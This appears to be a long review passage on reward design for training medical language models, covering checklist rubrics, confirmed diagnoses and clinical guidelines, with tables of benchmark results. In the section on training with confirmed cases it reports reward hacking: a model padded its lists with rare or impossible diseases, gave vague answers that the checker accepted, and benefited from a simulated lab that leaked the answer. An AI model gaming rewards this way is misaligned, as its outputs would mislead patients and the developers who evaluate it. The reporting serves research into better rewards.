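HealthBench measures finished models. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used checklists to train one. Their reward has almost the same form as HealthBench's score:

reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)

Each c is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and each w is that criterion's weight. If the only criterion is "the final answer matches the key", the formula gives the verifiable reward used for mathematics. A checklist can therefore extend the method that worked for R1-Zero to questions with no answer key.

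A team at Scale AI trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on about 20,000 medical questions. For each question, OpenAI's GPT-4o used a reference answer to write a rubric, with an average of 7.5 criteria. Qwen wrote 16 answers to each question, so checking every criterion separately takes about 2.4 million judgments for one pass through the questions. That is too many for physicians to make in practice, but GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, could make them.

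In one of their examples, a man's blood has become dangerously acidic. A standard formula gives 780 units of bicarbonate as the full correction, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 in the first four hours, because correcting too fast is risky. The rubric lists the formula and the safe dose as essential (weight 1.0 each), three other items as important (0.7 each), one as optional (0.3), and ignoring the danger of overcorrection as a pitfall (0.9). An answer that applied the formula to the patient's figures and told the doctor to give all 780 units would still earn at least 1.7 of the 5.3 available points, or 0.32. Better answers in the same group would score higher, but if the others only said "consult a specialist", training could favour the dangerous dose.

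Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the grader the whole rubric and having it choose one mark from 1 to 10. This method worked best, with a relative improvement of up to 31% on HealthBench over a grader that had no rubric. Fixed weights were more brittle. A grader that uses the whole rubric can give a low mark to an answer containing the lethal dose, however good the rest of the answer is, but developers lose the item-by-item record that made checklists attractive. One generic list for all questions did worse than rubrics written for each case.

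### Who needs to write the criteria

Physicians' time is the main cost of a checklist, so researchers have tested how much of one a language model can write. Gunjal and colleagues trained models on 3,500 HealthBench questions and tested them on 1,000 others, scoring all the results with the physicians' criteria.

| What the reward rested on | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| A grader's overall mark, no rubric | 23.9% |
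| A grader's overall mark, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Machine-written rubrics, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubrics | 34.8% |
| Machine-written rubrics, with a reference answer | 35.9% |

The physicians' rubrics did about as well as the machine's, though they should have had an advantage because physicians had written the test's criteria in the same way. The gap was 1.1 points on 1,000 questions, which could easily be chance. When the machine's rubrics were written without a reference answer, the score was 3.9 points lower than with one. Expert knowledge evidently helps, but a good reference answer can supply it instead of a checklist.

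In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the value of physicians' corrections more directly. They took 7,034 medical questions that people had asked chatbots, each with two answers, and had three physicians say which answer was better. GPT-5.1 then drafted a rubric to fit the majority's choice. One physician revised the draft and another audited the changes, and the pair approved 75% of the rubrics in the first round. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on each version of the rubrics and tested it on HealthBench and on LLMEval-Med, a separate medical test.

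| Qwen3-4B trained on | HealthBench | HealthBench Hard | LLMEval-Med, reasoning | LLMEval-Med, safety and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no rubrics | 40.6 | 5.2 | 39.2 | 66.1 |
| machine drafts | 46.9 | 21.2 | 39.2 | 85.3 |
| physician-revised rubrics | 51.0 | 22.9 | 46.1 | 81.7 |
| rubrics from shared principles | 51.1 | 24.4 | 42.2 | 80.7 |

On HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult conversations, the unrevised drafts alone accounted for 16.0 of the 17.7 points gained. The physicians' revisions added more than this on the full test and on reasoning. Lyu and colleagues credit the physicians with removing ambiguity and making safety behaviour more consistent, but the safety and ethics score was 3.6 points higher with the unrevised drafts. Physicians also influenced those drafts, because GPT-5.1 was given the information about which answer they had preferred.

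The work took 111 physicians 632 hours and cost $15,173. Each rubric cost about $2.16 and took about five and a half minutes, split between at least two physicians. That is cheap, but it gives the physicians very little time to notice what a plausible-looking draft has left out.

### Criteria that serve more than one case

Each rubric fits only one conversation, but training benefits from a variety of questions. When Lyu and colleagues held the amount of computation fixed, the model improved steadily as they increased the number of distinct questions, up to 20,000. To get rubrics for new questions, they worked with physicians to condense the existing rubrics into 119 principles, sorted by urgency, uncertainty, the user's expertise and the type of task. GPT-5.1 selects the principles that fit a new question and turns them into criteria. On the same 7,034 questions, these rubrics did about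 as well as the physician-revised ones, as the table's last row shows. Adding 16,872 questions raised the HealthBench Hard score to 27.2.

In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) reduced the physicians' criteria for HealthBench's health data tasks to 29 reusable ones. A program grouped criteria with similar meanings, such as "keeps the patient's details accurate" and "does not invent laboratory results", and experts corrected the groups and named the principle behind each. For each conversation, a language model rates the relevance of all 29 criteria and selects the most relevant, 11.5 on average. The reward adds 1 for each selected criterion the answer meets that describes good behavior, subtracts 1 for each that describes bad behavior, and divides the total by the number selected.

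Trained this way, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 0.345 on health data tasks it had not seen, against 0.321 with rubrics that GPT-4.1 wrote for each case and 0.278 with a single instruction to be helpful. It scored only 0.051 when the selection step was skipped and all 29 criteria were applied to every conversation. Yang and colleagues found that the method was competitive with physicians' case-specific rubrics and produced shorter answers. They note that two experts spent a few weeks on validation, whereas 262 physicians contributed to HealthBench over 11 months. But the 29 criteria summarize what those physicians wrote, so only later users save time.

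The summary loses some of the clinical judgement. One of the 29 criteria reads, "The answer should provide a combination therapy", which was presumably right for the cases it came from but would be wrong for many others. The summary also drops the physicians' points. An answer loses 1 point for harmful advice and gains 1 for laying out a clinical note in the standard format, so when both criteria apply, good formatting cancels out the harm. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights ignore severity.

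### What a list written in advance leaves out

Suppose the short reply about warfarin also recommends ginkgo, a herbal supplement that may itself increase bleeding. None of the five criteria mentions herbal supplements, so the reply still scores 0.65.

Some evidence suggests that language models are poor at predicting the mistakes that pitfall criteria should penalize. When Gunjal and colleagues removed all the pitfall criteria from their machine-written rubrics, the trained model's score stayed at 37.2%. They suggest that writing useful pitfall criteria requires foreseeing how a model will go wrong, which often takes human intuition and expertise. The physicians behind HealthBench Professional had an advantage because each wrote a rubric for a conversation they had personally had with a model.

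A catch-all criterion such as Health-SCORE's "includes potentially harmful advice" would cover the ginkgo, but applying it would require knowing about ginkgo and warfarin. Much of the case for checklists is that their criteria are concrete enough to apply without medical expertise, and a catch-all leaves the hard judgement to the grader. A sensible rubric probably needs both kinds of criteria, with the most capable grader available applying the catch-all.

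Like the Med-PaLM ratings, a checklist for a fixed conversation covers only one reply, so it can give points for asking the baby's age but not for using the answer well.

Developers can fix some omissions by adding criteria as new mistakes appear. Yang and colleagues recommend periodic updates, partly because a model may learn to exploit the current criteria. Someone with medical training must then keep reading new answers after the checklist is written, though reading a sample would still take far less time than rating every answer.

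## Rewarding the right diagnosis in cases where it has been confirmed

Physicians may disagree over what belongs on a checklist, but later evidence sometimes confirms which disease a patient had. For example, a pathologist may find lymphoma in a lump that a surgeon removed, a laboratory may grow a bacterium from a blood sample, or the illness may take a course that only one disease explains. A developer can then reward a model for naming that disease.

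This reward is closer than any rating or rubric to the answer key that R1-Zero learned from. An answer that names the wrong disease earns nothing, however fluent it is. The confirmed diagnosis also comes with the case, so no physician has to write criteria. Most importantly, raters can reward a correct diagnosis only if they recognise it, and on the hardest cases many would not. A biopsy can confirm a diagnosis that raters would miss, so a model trained on biopsy results could in principle become a better diagnostician than the raters.

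### A century of case challenges

Most of the evidence comes from the clinicopathological conferences of Massachusetts General Hospital, which Richard Cabot introduced in 1923 to the journal that is now the *New England Journal of Medicine*. An expert who usually had no part in the patient's care receives an account of the case and reasons towards a differential diagnosis, a list of the diseases that could explain it. The published case then gives the later tests and the final diagnosis. *Advancing Medical Artificial Intelligence Using a Century of Cases* (Buckley, Conci and colleagues, 2025) collected all 7,102 cases published up to February 2025 and used them to build a set of tests called CPC-Bench.

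Researchers usually score a differential by whether the right disease comes first (top-1 accuracy) or anywhere in the first ten places (top-10 accuracy). Top-10 accuracy favours long lists, and physicians tend to write short ones. In *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, the published version of the AMIE consultation study, primary care physicians listed 5.36 diseases on average, while AMIE always listed ten.

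Someone must also decide when two names mean the same disease. One physician may write "bacterial endocarditis", an infection of the heart's lining, and another may add the name of the bacterium, though both would treat the patient in the same way. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, had OpenAI's o3 compare each answer with the published diagnosis on a scale that physicians wrote:

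- 5: the same disease, or a more specific version of it.
- 4: the right core disease with a minor detail missing or slightly wrong, so that treatment would hardly change.
- 3: the right general category, but with a major error that would change the tests or the outlook.
- 2: only a superficial resemblance.
- 1: no meaningful overlap, so that acting on the answer would probably cause harm.

The Microsoft team counted scores of 4 and 5 as correct. When physicians graded 112 of the same diagnoses, they disagreed with o3 on five, and in four of those they thought o3 had been too strict. Buckley's team used GPT-4.1 for a similar task, and it matched physicians' verdicts on 86% of 1,467 lists. The reward still depends on a language model's judgement, but whether two names mean the same disease is a much narrower question than whether advice is good.

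### How well models do on these cases

*Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of Google's AMIE on 302 conference cases. Two clinicians from a group of 20 read each case, and each first wrote a differential diagnosis without help. One then revised their differential using search engines and medical references, while the other could also use AMIE.

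| | Right disease first | Right disease in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians without help | 15.9% | 33.6% |
| Clinicians with search | 24.3% | 44.5% |
| Clinicians with AMIE | 25.2% | 51.8% |
| AMIE alone | 29.2% | 59.1% |

AMIE kept its lead, with an accuracy of 59.4%, when the researchers cut each of its lists to the length of the clinician's, so its longer lists don't explain the lead. The clinicians who used AMIE did worse than AMIE alone, and patients who consult chatbots can also fail to benefit from the medical information a model contains.

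Models improved quickly after that. On 377 cases in CPC-Bench, o3 ranked the right diagnosis first in 60% and in its top ten in 84%. Buckley and colleagues consider top-10 accuracy on the written cases nearly saturated.

Those tests give the whole case presentation at once, whereas a doctor has to decide what to ask. Nori and colleagues therefore turned 304 cases into their Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark. The physician or model starts with two or three sentences about the patient, asks questions, orders tests and then commits to one diagnosis. Another language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only when specifically asked for it. Each visit costs $300, and test prices come from an American health system's price list.

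The team also built MAI-DxO, a system that makes one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps track of the most likely diseases, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading theory, one watches the cost and one checks the panel's work. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Working alone, o3 suspected an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and reached the right diagnosis at a cost of $795.

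| | Correct diagnosis | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, low-cost setting | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The 21 physicians were generalists, attempted only the 56 newest cases, and could not use search engines or other outside resources. The experts at the original conferences are a tougher comparison. Buckley and colleagues found that these experts named the final diagnosis in 86% of cases from the 2000s and 2010s, and that o3 did so in 87%. Models therefore probably match specialists on written cases, which is less than Microsoft's table suggests but still remarkable.

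Models have more room for improvement on images. Given only the pictures and tables from 356 cases, o3 put the right disease first in 19%. *CaseScope* (2026), a November test on microscope images of tissue, found that proprietary models named the exact disease in 30.3% to 60.6% of cases, depending on the model. Multiple-choice questions would make a poor reward because they would reinforce lucky guesses. When models on the same test chose from ten options, their accuracy ranged from 57.3% to 78.3%. It fell to between 31.9% and 61.7% when they had to pick the right answer in all ten orderings of the options, so some of the correct choices were evidently luck. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) cites a similar gap on another test, where OpenAI's o1 solved 61.9% of cases with options and 31.1% without.

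### Training on confirmed cases

Training needs far more cases than one journal can publish. *MedCaseReasoning* (2025) filtered 98,994 published case reports down to 14,489 that pair a diagnosis with the clinicians' own reasoning. Three open medical models learned to imitate that reasoning, and their diagnostic accuracy rose by a relative 29% on average, which would take a model from 30% to about 39%. They also improved on the *New England Journal* cases, which the researchers had kept out of training.

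Reinforcement learning can go further than imitation because the model doesn't have to follow a clinician's route to the answer. HuatuoGPT-o1, from 2024, was an early medical model trained to reason in steps that a checker could verify. Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, used GRPO to train a small Qwen model on 959 Chinese pathology cases. The model reads the patient's history and a description of the tissue, lists up to ten possible diseases and asks for further tests. A larger Qwen model then looks for the confirmed diagnosis on the list. If it is in place i on a list of n diseases, then

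reward = e^(−i/τ) / (e^(−1/τ) + e^(−2/τ) + … + e^(−n/τ))

If the diagnosis isn't on the list, this part of the reward is 0. The setting τ controls how much the list's length affects the reward. At τ = 0.8, a correct diagnosis in first place earns 0.73 on a list of three and 0.71 on a list of ten. At τ = 1.5, it earns 0.56 and 0.49, so a longer list lowers the reward more. Hua's team used 0.8 for the model's first list, when it should consider many possibilities, and 1.5 once test results had arrived. The model could earn another 0.1 by requesting tests that would distinguish between the listed diseases.

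The model learned to cheat in two ways during training. One was to add rare diseases to its answer in every case, because occasionally one of them was correct. Some of these additions were impossible, such as diseases of the opposite sex. The formula appears to discourage padding, but GRPO probably undid much of that effect on hard cases. Suppose three of four answers miss the disease and the fourth lists it fourth out of ten. At τ = 0.8, that answer gets a reward of only 0.017. But if the answers are otherwise equal, dividing by the standard deviation gives it an advantage of +1.7, the same as if its reward had been 1.0.

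The other trick was to answer with a vague category that fitted many diseases, including the right one. The checker tended to accept such answers, though they would be of little use to a patient.

Hua and colleagues responded with a penalty of 0.3 and stricter instructions for the checker. A list now gets no credit for the diagnosis, and receives the penalty, if any entry names a disease that doesn't exist or plainly contradicts the truth, such as testicular cancer when the patient has ovarian cancer. To catch vague answers, they also gave the checker the similar diseases that the original case report had considered. An entry that matches most of them is too broad to count.

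The team compared this design with simpler ones:

| Reward for the diagnosis | Right disease on first list | Right final diagnosis | Average length of first list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if on the list, otherwise 0 | 62.4% | 31.4% | 9.56 |
| τ = 0.8 throughout | 65.2% | 32.5% | 8.66 |
| τ = 1.5 throughout | 57.2% | 31.6% | 7.25 |
| τ = 0.8, then 1.5 | 64.8% | 38.2% | 7.39 |

Under the all-or-nothing reward, the model filled nearly all ten places. The two-stage version gave the best final diagnoses and beat a model of the same size trained by imitation, which got 30.1% right. HuatuoGPT-o1 had the right disease on its first list in 37.7% of cases, though it often didn't follow the required format.

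The penalty at best reduced the cheating. In one published example, a 96-year-old woman had a growth on her eyelid that was Kaposi sarcoma, a cancer that forms abnormal blood vessels. Eight of the ten entries on the trained model's first list began with "metastatic", including "metastatic tumor", which is too vague to be useful, and "metastatic lipoma", although a lipoma is benign. Kaposi sarcoma wasn't on the list. The model then ordered molecular tests without specifying what to look for, and the program that simulated the laboratory, which had access to the answer, returned a result showing the virus that causes Kaposi sarcoma. The model's final diagnosis was correct and would have received full marks in training. The check for vagueness also had gaps, since only 384 of the 959 training cases came with a list of similar diseases.

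A model can also name the right disease without gathering enough evidence to justify it. Zhan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMed-RL*, tried to prevent this in simulated consultations based on published cases of rare disease. The model questions the patient, orders tests and requests specialists' reports over 20 to 30 decisions. For a case with images, its reward is

reward = d × (0.10 + 0.90 × √c)

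Here d is the credit for the diagnosis, from 0 to 1, and c is the share of the available imaging records for which the model has obtained a specialist's report. A correct diagnosis earns 0.10 if the model has no reports, 0.55 if it has reports for a quarter of the records, and 1 if it has reports for all of them.

The trained model diagnosed 37.1% of 2,500 cases correctly, 12.4 percentage points more than after imitation alone. Its score fell to 32.5% when Zhan's team counted only diagnoses for which the model had collected at least half of the available test findings. About one in eight of its correct diagnoses therefore rested on less than half of those findings. Physicians reviewed 200 of the consultations that ended in an accepted diagnosis and rated 83% of them 4 or 5 out of 5 for grounding in evidence. But the formula doesn't penalize ordering tests, so it could teach a model to order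 more than the patient needs.

### Where confirmation runs out

Published cases differ greatly from the questions that people bring to a chatbot. None of the patients in Microsoft's 304 cases was healthy or had a harmless condition, so the study couldn't measure how often a system finds disease that isn't there. A model trained only on such cases would never earn a reward for answering that a fever probably comes from a passing virus, even though that is often true, and it might learn to diagnose rare diseases too often. Adding ordinary cases is difficult because confirmed diagnoses come mostly from patients whose doctors were worried enough to investigate.

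The people who wrote up the cases had also already picked out the facts that mattered. Buckley and colleagues tested the effect of this by giving o3 one stage of each patient's history at a time. After the first stage, the right disease appeared on its list in only 27% of cases. When the researchers removed normal findings, such as the absence of swollen lymph nodes, which a doctor has to look for, the models' top-1 accuracy fell by four or five points on average. A parent's short message about a feverish baby resembles the first stage much more than the finished case.

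Some "confirmed" diagnoses rest on weaker evidence than a biopsy. Buckley's team took the final diagnosis from the last section of each case with "diagnosis" in its heading. If a case has no later section on pathology, this diagnosis may be the expert's own conclusion, and the experts were wrong about one time in seven even in their best decades. McDuff's set includes ten psychiatric cases, and no tissue sample or blood test can confirm the diagnosis for most psychiatric conditions. Researchers can remove doubtful cases. *AI Consilium* (2026) uses a collection whose compilers dropped ten of 310 cases because they lacked a definitive diagnosis or were too long for the model. Filtering makes the reward more accurate but limits it to the parts of medicine where tests can confirm a diagnosis.

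The case and its answer may also have been in a model's training data. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) checked for this by comparing results on 61 conference cases, some published before the end of the model's training data and some after. In an older study, on 56 cases with no overlap with its training data, AMIE had the right disease in its top ten in 55.4%, slightly below its overall figure, and its top-1 accuracy was higher. Nori's and Buckley's teams, also in older studies, found no drop on newer cases. Memorization therefore probably explains little of these scores, but it could be more harmful in training, because a model that recalls the published answer gets the full reward, and GRPO then strengthens recall instead of reasoning.

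Knowing the diagnosis often doesn't settle what advice is right. *Reinforcement Learning In Partially Verifiable Environments for Colon Cancer Treatment Planning* (2026) covers patients whose disease is known, but notes that the treatment an oncologist chose may not be the only defensible one. Its reward therefore relies on a language model, which compares the whole process with the oncologist's plan and gives marks from 0 to 5 for gathering information, choosing a treatment and reasoning. *AI Consilium* uses the published diagnosis to check a model's diagnosis, but doesn't treat it as enough to judge all of the patient's care. The original AMIE study avoided the problem by excluding 23 of 326 cases because they were mainly about how to manage the patient, according to its preprint, *Towards Accurate Differential Diagnosis with Large Language Models* (2023).

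The parent of the feverish baby wanted to know whether to go to the hospital. A reply could correctly name a virus and still be dangerous if it doesn't say which signs call for urgent care. One that asks the baby's age, lists those signs and says when to go to the hospital would earn no reward because it doesn't name a disease. The reward is also the same for every wrong diagnosis, whether the mistake leads to a wasted trip or keeps a child with meningitis at home. A developer can make the diagnosis one part of a larger reward, as *ResidencyRL* does, but must then find another way to score the advice.

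## Grading answers against clinical practice guidelines

A clinical practice guideline, unlike a diagnosis, might settle whether the parent should take the feverish baby to hospital tonight. Professional societies, governments and international bodies publish these sets of recommendations for care. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes them for the health service in England, has one on fever in children under five. NICE counts a temperature of 38°C or more in a baby under three months as a sign of high risk. It recommends that a health professional see such a baby in person within two hours, even if the baby's life doesn't seem to be in immediate danger. A developer could reward replies that agree with this advice.

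One reason to grade answers against guidelines is that a guideline panel searches the research on a question and debates it before recommending anything, whereas the physicians who corrected the *ClinAlign* rubrics spent only minutes on each. Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, object that HealthBench relies on expert opinion, which risks making regional biases and individual clinicians' habits the standard. A guideline doesn't change with the physicians a developer hires. It is also public and dated, so outsiders can find the passage behind a criterion and complain to the issuing body if they think the passage is wrong. Guidelines also supply plenty of material. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) draws 32,155 recommendations from several countries' guidelines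 and builds a conversation around each one.

### How a panel reaches a recommendation

The panel for *Canadian Consensus Recommendations for the Management of Operable Stage II/III Non-Small-Cell Lung Cancer* framed each question by the patients, the treatment, the alternative and the outcome, a format called PICO. The lead authors searched two databases for articles published between 1990 and October 2023. A wider group took part in a Delphi process, in which experts vote in rounds and see the results of each round before the next. Members graded each recommendation and its supporting evidence separately. The evidence grades ran from A, for good data from several randomised trials, down to a grade for expert opinion alone.

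Many panels use GRADE, a system that keeps these two judgements apart. One is the certainty of the evidence, meaning how sure the panel is of a treatment's effect, and it can be high, moderate, low or very low. As *Heart Failure Management in 2023* explains, high certainty means that further research is very unlikely to change the panel's confidence in its estimate. At moderate certainty, further research may change the estimate itself. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies usually start at low. Reviewers then look for weaknesses in five areas, which *Clinical practice recommendations on the management of perioperative cardiac arrest* lists:

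- risk of bias: flaws in the studies' methods
- inconsistency: results that disagree with one another
- indirectness: patients, treatments or outcomes that differ from those in the question
- imprecision: too few data to pin down the effect
- other considerations, such as unfavourable results that never reached a journal.

The other judgement is whether the recommendation is strong or weak. The panel weighs benefits against harms and considers what patients value. The strength of a recommendation can differ from the certainty of the evidence. No one would run a trial that keeps feverish newborns at home, so the evidence for urgent assessment will always have gaps, but a panel can still recommend it strongly because a missed infection may kill. Excellent trials may show that a drug slightly lowers a small risk, and a panel may still recommend it only weakly because many people would rather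 not take a pill every day.

### Turning one recommendation into points

*MedGuideX* (Shen, Cao and colleagues, 2026) turns recommendations into rules that a program can run, and most of its steps also work for a checklist. It first extracts the patients concerned, the condition, the action, any exceptions and the grade of evidence. In the NICE recommendation, the patients are babies under three months, the condition is a temperature of 38°C or higher, and the action is an in-person assessment within two hours. NICE also notes that some vaccinations can cause a fever at this age.

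The next step is to write an if–then rule:

if age < 3 months and temperature ≥ 38°C, then assessment in person within 2 hours

The rubric's writer must then check the rule against the case. The parent gave neither an age nor a temperature, so the rule can't be applied yet. The writer, not NICE, has to specify in the criterion how a good reply handles the missing facts.

The last step is to attach points and a source. The points here are invented.

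| Criterion | Points | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the baby's age and temperature, or says that a baby under three months with 38°C or more must be seen within two hours | +8 | NICE, fever in under-fives: edition, date and passage |
| Mentions that a recent vaccination can cause fever at this age | +1 | Note in the same guideline |
| Advises waiting overnight without establishing that the baby is at least three months old | −8 | Same passage as the first criterion |

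NICE's firm wording supports a high number for the first criterion but doesn't specify what it should be. A useful test is to change one fact. If the parent had written that the baby was eight weeks old with a temperature of 38.5°C, a good reply would have to tell the family to get the baby seen. If the baby were eight months old, this rule would no longer apply and other recommendations would apply instead. Shen and colleagues generate such pairs automatically to teach a model how the right decision changes with the patient.

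### Rubrics built from guidelines

Mutisya and colleagues propose a reward of this kind that would link each criterion to a version-controlled guideline, weight it by its GRADE rating and let the patient's context override it. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *GAPS*, built a similar system for testing models. They started with an American guideline on non-small-cell lung cancer from the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, collected three levels of citations from it, and froze the collection. For each question, a program frames a PICO query and searches guidelines first, then systematic reviews, then trials and weaker studies. It drafts an answer and extracts the criteria from that answer.

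The published set has 92 questions and 1,691 criteria. The three tiers of positive criteria cover what an answer must have, should have and might usefully add. Penalties rise with the possible harm, and one critical error, such as recommending a drug the patient must not take, reduces the score to zero. The warfarin reply that called ibuprofen safe earned 0.15 under HealthBench's scoring, but would score 0 here if that error counted as critical. Three language models decided by majority vote which criteria each answer met, and the automated results agreed with the consensus of five senior clinicians 90% of the time.

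OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.72 on questions of fact, 0.70 on explanations and 0.68 on decisions that the evidence fully supported. It scored 0.45 on decisions with only partial support, such as how to manage a lung nodule during pregnancy, but there were only seven of those questions. Their rubrics had about 12 positive criteria each, as many as the rubrics for other questions. When evidence is scarce, the program widens its search to other populations and related treatments, so some of these criteria are probably based on analogy, though they look as authoritative as the rest.

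Chen's team criticises HealthBench because physicians chose and weighted its criteria without a stated link to the evidence. Criteria written this way may differ less from guidelines than the criticism implies. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes*, examined the physician-written criteria in HealthBench Professional. They could trace about 86% of those that concerned clinical facts or decisions directly to a passage in a guideline or similar document. Physicians evidently already rely on guidelines, and a formal link mainly lets other people check the connection. Such sources may still lack some of what physicians look for. Chen, Maiga and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation*, had a program write rubrics from retrieved medical evidence. These rubrics scored higher than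 GPT-4o's for alignment with HealthBench's clinical intent, but still only 50.2%.

A Chinese test from November 2026 has the most thorough links so far between grading criteria and their sources. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 14 clinicians build 1,536 items with 6,411 criteria, drawing on about 40,000 vetted documents. Each criterion that makes a medical claim cites a specific passage in a specific version of its source. The benchmark records the certainty of the evidence separately from the strength of the recommendation. Reviewers also checked that the evidence applied to the patient, given factors such as age, other illnesses and medicines.

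| Type of item | Items | Range of scores for ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on guidelines | 319 | 0.975–0.997 |
| Short cases with a stated question | 852 | 0.292–0.658 |
| Real laboratory reports with no stated problem | 365 | 0.182–0.447 |

The models knew the guidelines almost perfectly but did far worse at applying them. Today's models would therefore learn almost nothing from being rewarded for reciting recommendations, and much more from being rewarded for applying them. In *Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines*, most models still made mistakes when given the right guideline, so supplying the text with the question doesn't fully solve the problem.

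Some of the low scores are less worrying because an answer could reach the right conclusion and still lose points. On the laboratory reports, models averaged 0.770 for spotting the relevant findings but only 0.165 for matching them to evidence. The prompt asked only for an interpretation, but to earn points for matching, an answer had to state the rule and name its source, usually a Chinese guideline. Using these criteria as a reward would teach a model to cite guidelines, which helps a clinician who wants to check the advice but does little for a frightened parent.

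### Training on guideline rewards

Guidelines can also supply a verifiable reward. Shen's team compiled each rule into a short computer program, invented patients by choosing values for variables such as age and test results, and ran the program to find the recommended decision. During reinforcement learning, an answer in the right format received a reward of 1 if it matched that decision and 0 if it didn't.

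The trained 9-billion-parameter model averaged 58.8% on four tests of medical knowledge and reasoning, up from 53.3% before training. When the researchers instead trained the same starting model on the guidelines' raw text, its average fell to 48.5%. With a reward from a language model that compared the reasoning with retrieved guidelines, the average was 56.2%. The model seems to learn more from executable rules than from the prose they come from, though none of the four tests measured advice to patients.

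A model can follow a guideline's steps and still give the wrong answer. Bhatt and Zitnik call this the path–answer gap in *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning* (2026). They also point out that more than one set of steps can be right. For example, NICE and the Brazilian Society of Cardiology follow different steps to the same advice on when to use a blood test for heart damage. A reward that accepted only NICE's steps would penalise a model that correctly followed the Brazilian ones.

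Their method, GUIDER, has the model generate several plausible routes for each case and gives more weight to those that better cover the guideline's own steps. It then rewards an answer according to

reward = a + 0.2 × a × p

Here a is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and p measures how well the answer's steps agree with the weighted routes. A wrong answer gets no reward, no matter how closely it follows the guideline. *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Reasoning* (2025) uses a similar product in one of its rewards to train a model to match the American College of Radiology's ratings of when a scan is appropriate.

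Bhatt and Zitnik compared ways of training Qwen3-14B on questions about cancer care:

| Training | Accuracy of answers | Adherence to guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3 | 47.2 |
| Imitating correct answers | 78.0 | 53.1 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning for correct answers | 80.1 | 54.5 |
| Imitating answers and guideline steps | 64.0 | 71.3 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning for both | 68.2 | 71.6 |
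| GUIDER | 82.5 | 73.5 |

Imitating the guideline's steps, rather than answers alone, raised adherence by 18 points but lowered accuracy by 14. This is strong evidence against using adherence as the whole reward. GUIDER improved both, but it measures agreement between steps by shared words, so a clinically identical step worded differently can lose credit.

### Weak, colliding and outdated recommendations

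Many guideline recommendations have little research behind them. In *JAMA* in 2019, Fanaroff and colleagues reported that only 8.5% of the recommendations in the main American cardiology guidelines, and 14.2% of those in the European ones, had the highest level of evidence. *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology and American Heart Association guidelines*, a later review covering 2013 to 2024, puts the share at 3–9% in fields such as heart rhythm and valve disease. *Assessing the Evidence Behind Guidelines in Cardiothoracic Surgery* includes a 2025 guideline on obtaining donor lungs in which none of the 35 recommendations reached that level. Replacing HealthBench's physicians with a guideline therefore often means replacing one group's opinion with another's, although the guideline panel has at least debated its opinion and labelled it as such.

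A developer could use those labels to set the points. *Too much evidence, too little time* (2026) describes a system that turns research into recommendations and multiplies the score of each claim by 1.00 if it comes from a meta-analysis and by 0.25 if it is expert opinion. Using these multipliers in a rubric could be dangerous. If the advice to have a feverish newborn seen urgently rested on expert opinion, its 8 points would shrink to 2, and it would count for less than a 3-point criterion about fever medicine backed by a meta-analysis.

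Points should follow the strength of the recommendation. The American classification in *Expert Consensus Statement*, from the Japanese Heart Rhythm Society, runs from class I, where the benefit clearly outweighs the risk, to class III, for treatments that don't help or may harm. A reply could earn the most points for recommending a class I treatment and lose points for recommending a class III one. The certainty of the evidence can determine how confidently the reply should be worded, as in Zhao's test, which distinguishes findings "suggestive of" a disease from those "diagnostic of" it. Grades from different societies still need conversion, because heart failure panels define their levels differently and apply them with different judgement.

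Most guidelines cover one disease, but many patients have several. In a 2005 *JAMA* paper, Boyd and colleagues considered a hypothetical 79-year-old woman with five common conditions, including diabetes and osteoporosis. Following the guideline for each condition would have put her on 12 medicines.

Kaul and Khurshid describe a real patient, an 87-year-old woman with heart failure and swollen feet who often missed her medicines. One of her drugs, diltiazem, was causing the swelling, and the furosemide she took to treat it was worsening her low potassium. Her physician replaced the diltiazem and reduced the furosemide. OpenEvidence, a medical AI service that cites guidelines, proposed more furosemide and two additional drugs. ChatGPT for Clinicians also missed the cause. The researchers chose this case to make their point, so it doesn't show how often such mistakes happen. But a reward for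 agreeing with the heart failure guideline would probably have favoured the worse plan.

*Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (2026) uses software to turn recommendations into pairs of conditions and actions, which makes contradictions easier to detect. Mutisya's contextual override would let the reward depart from a guideline when the patient's circumstances require it. But for a patient like this one, a physician would have to study the individual case to decide whether they do, much as physicians study cases when they write a checklist.

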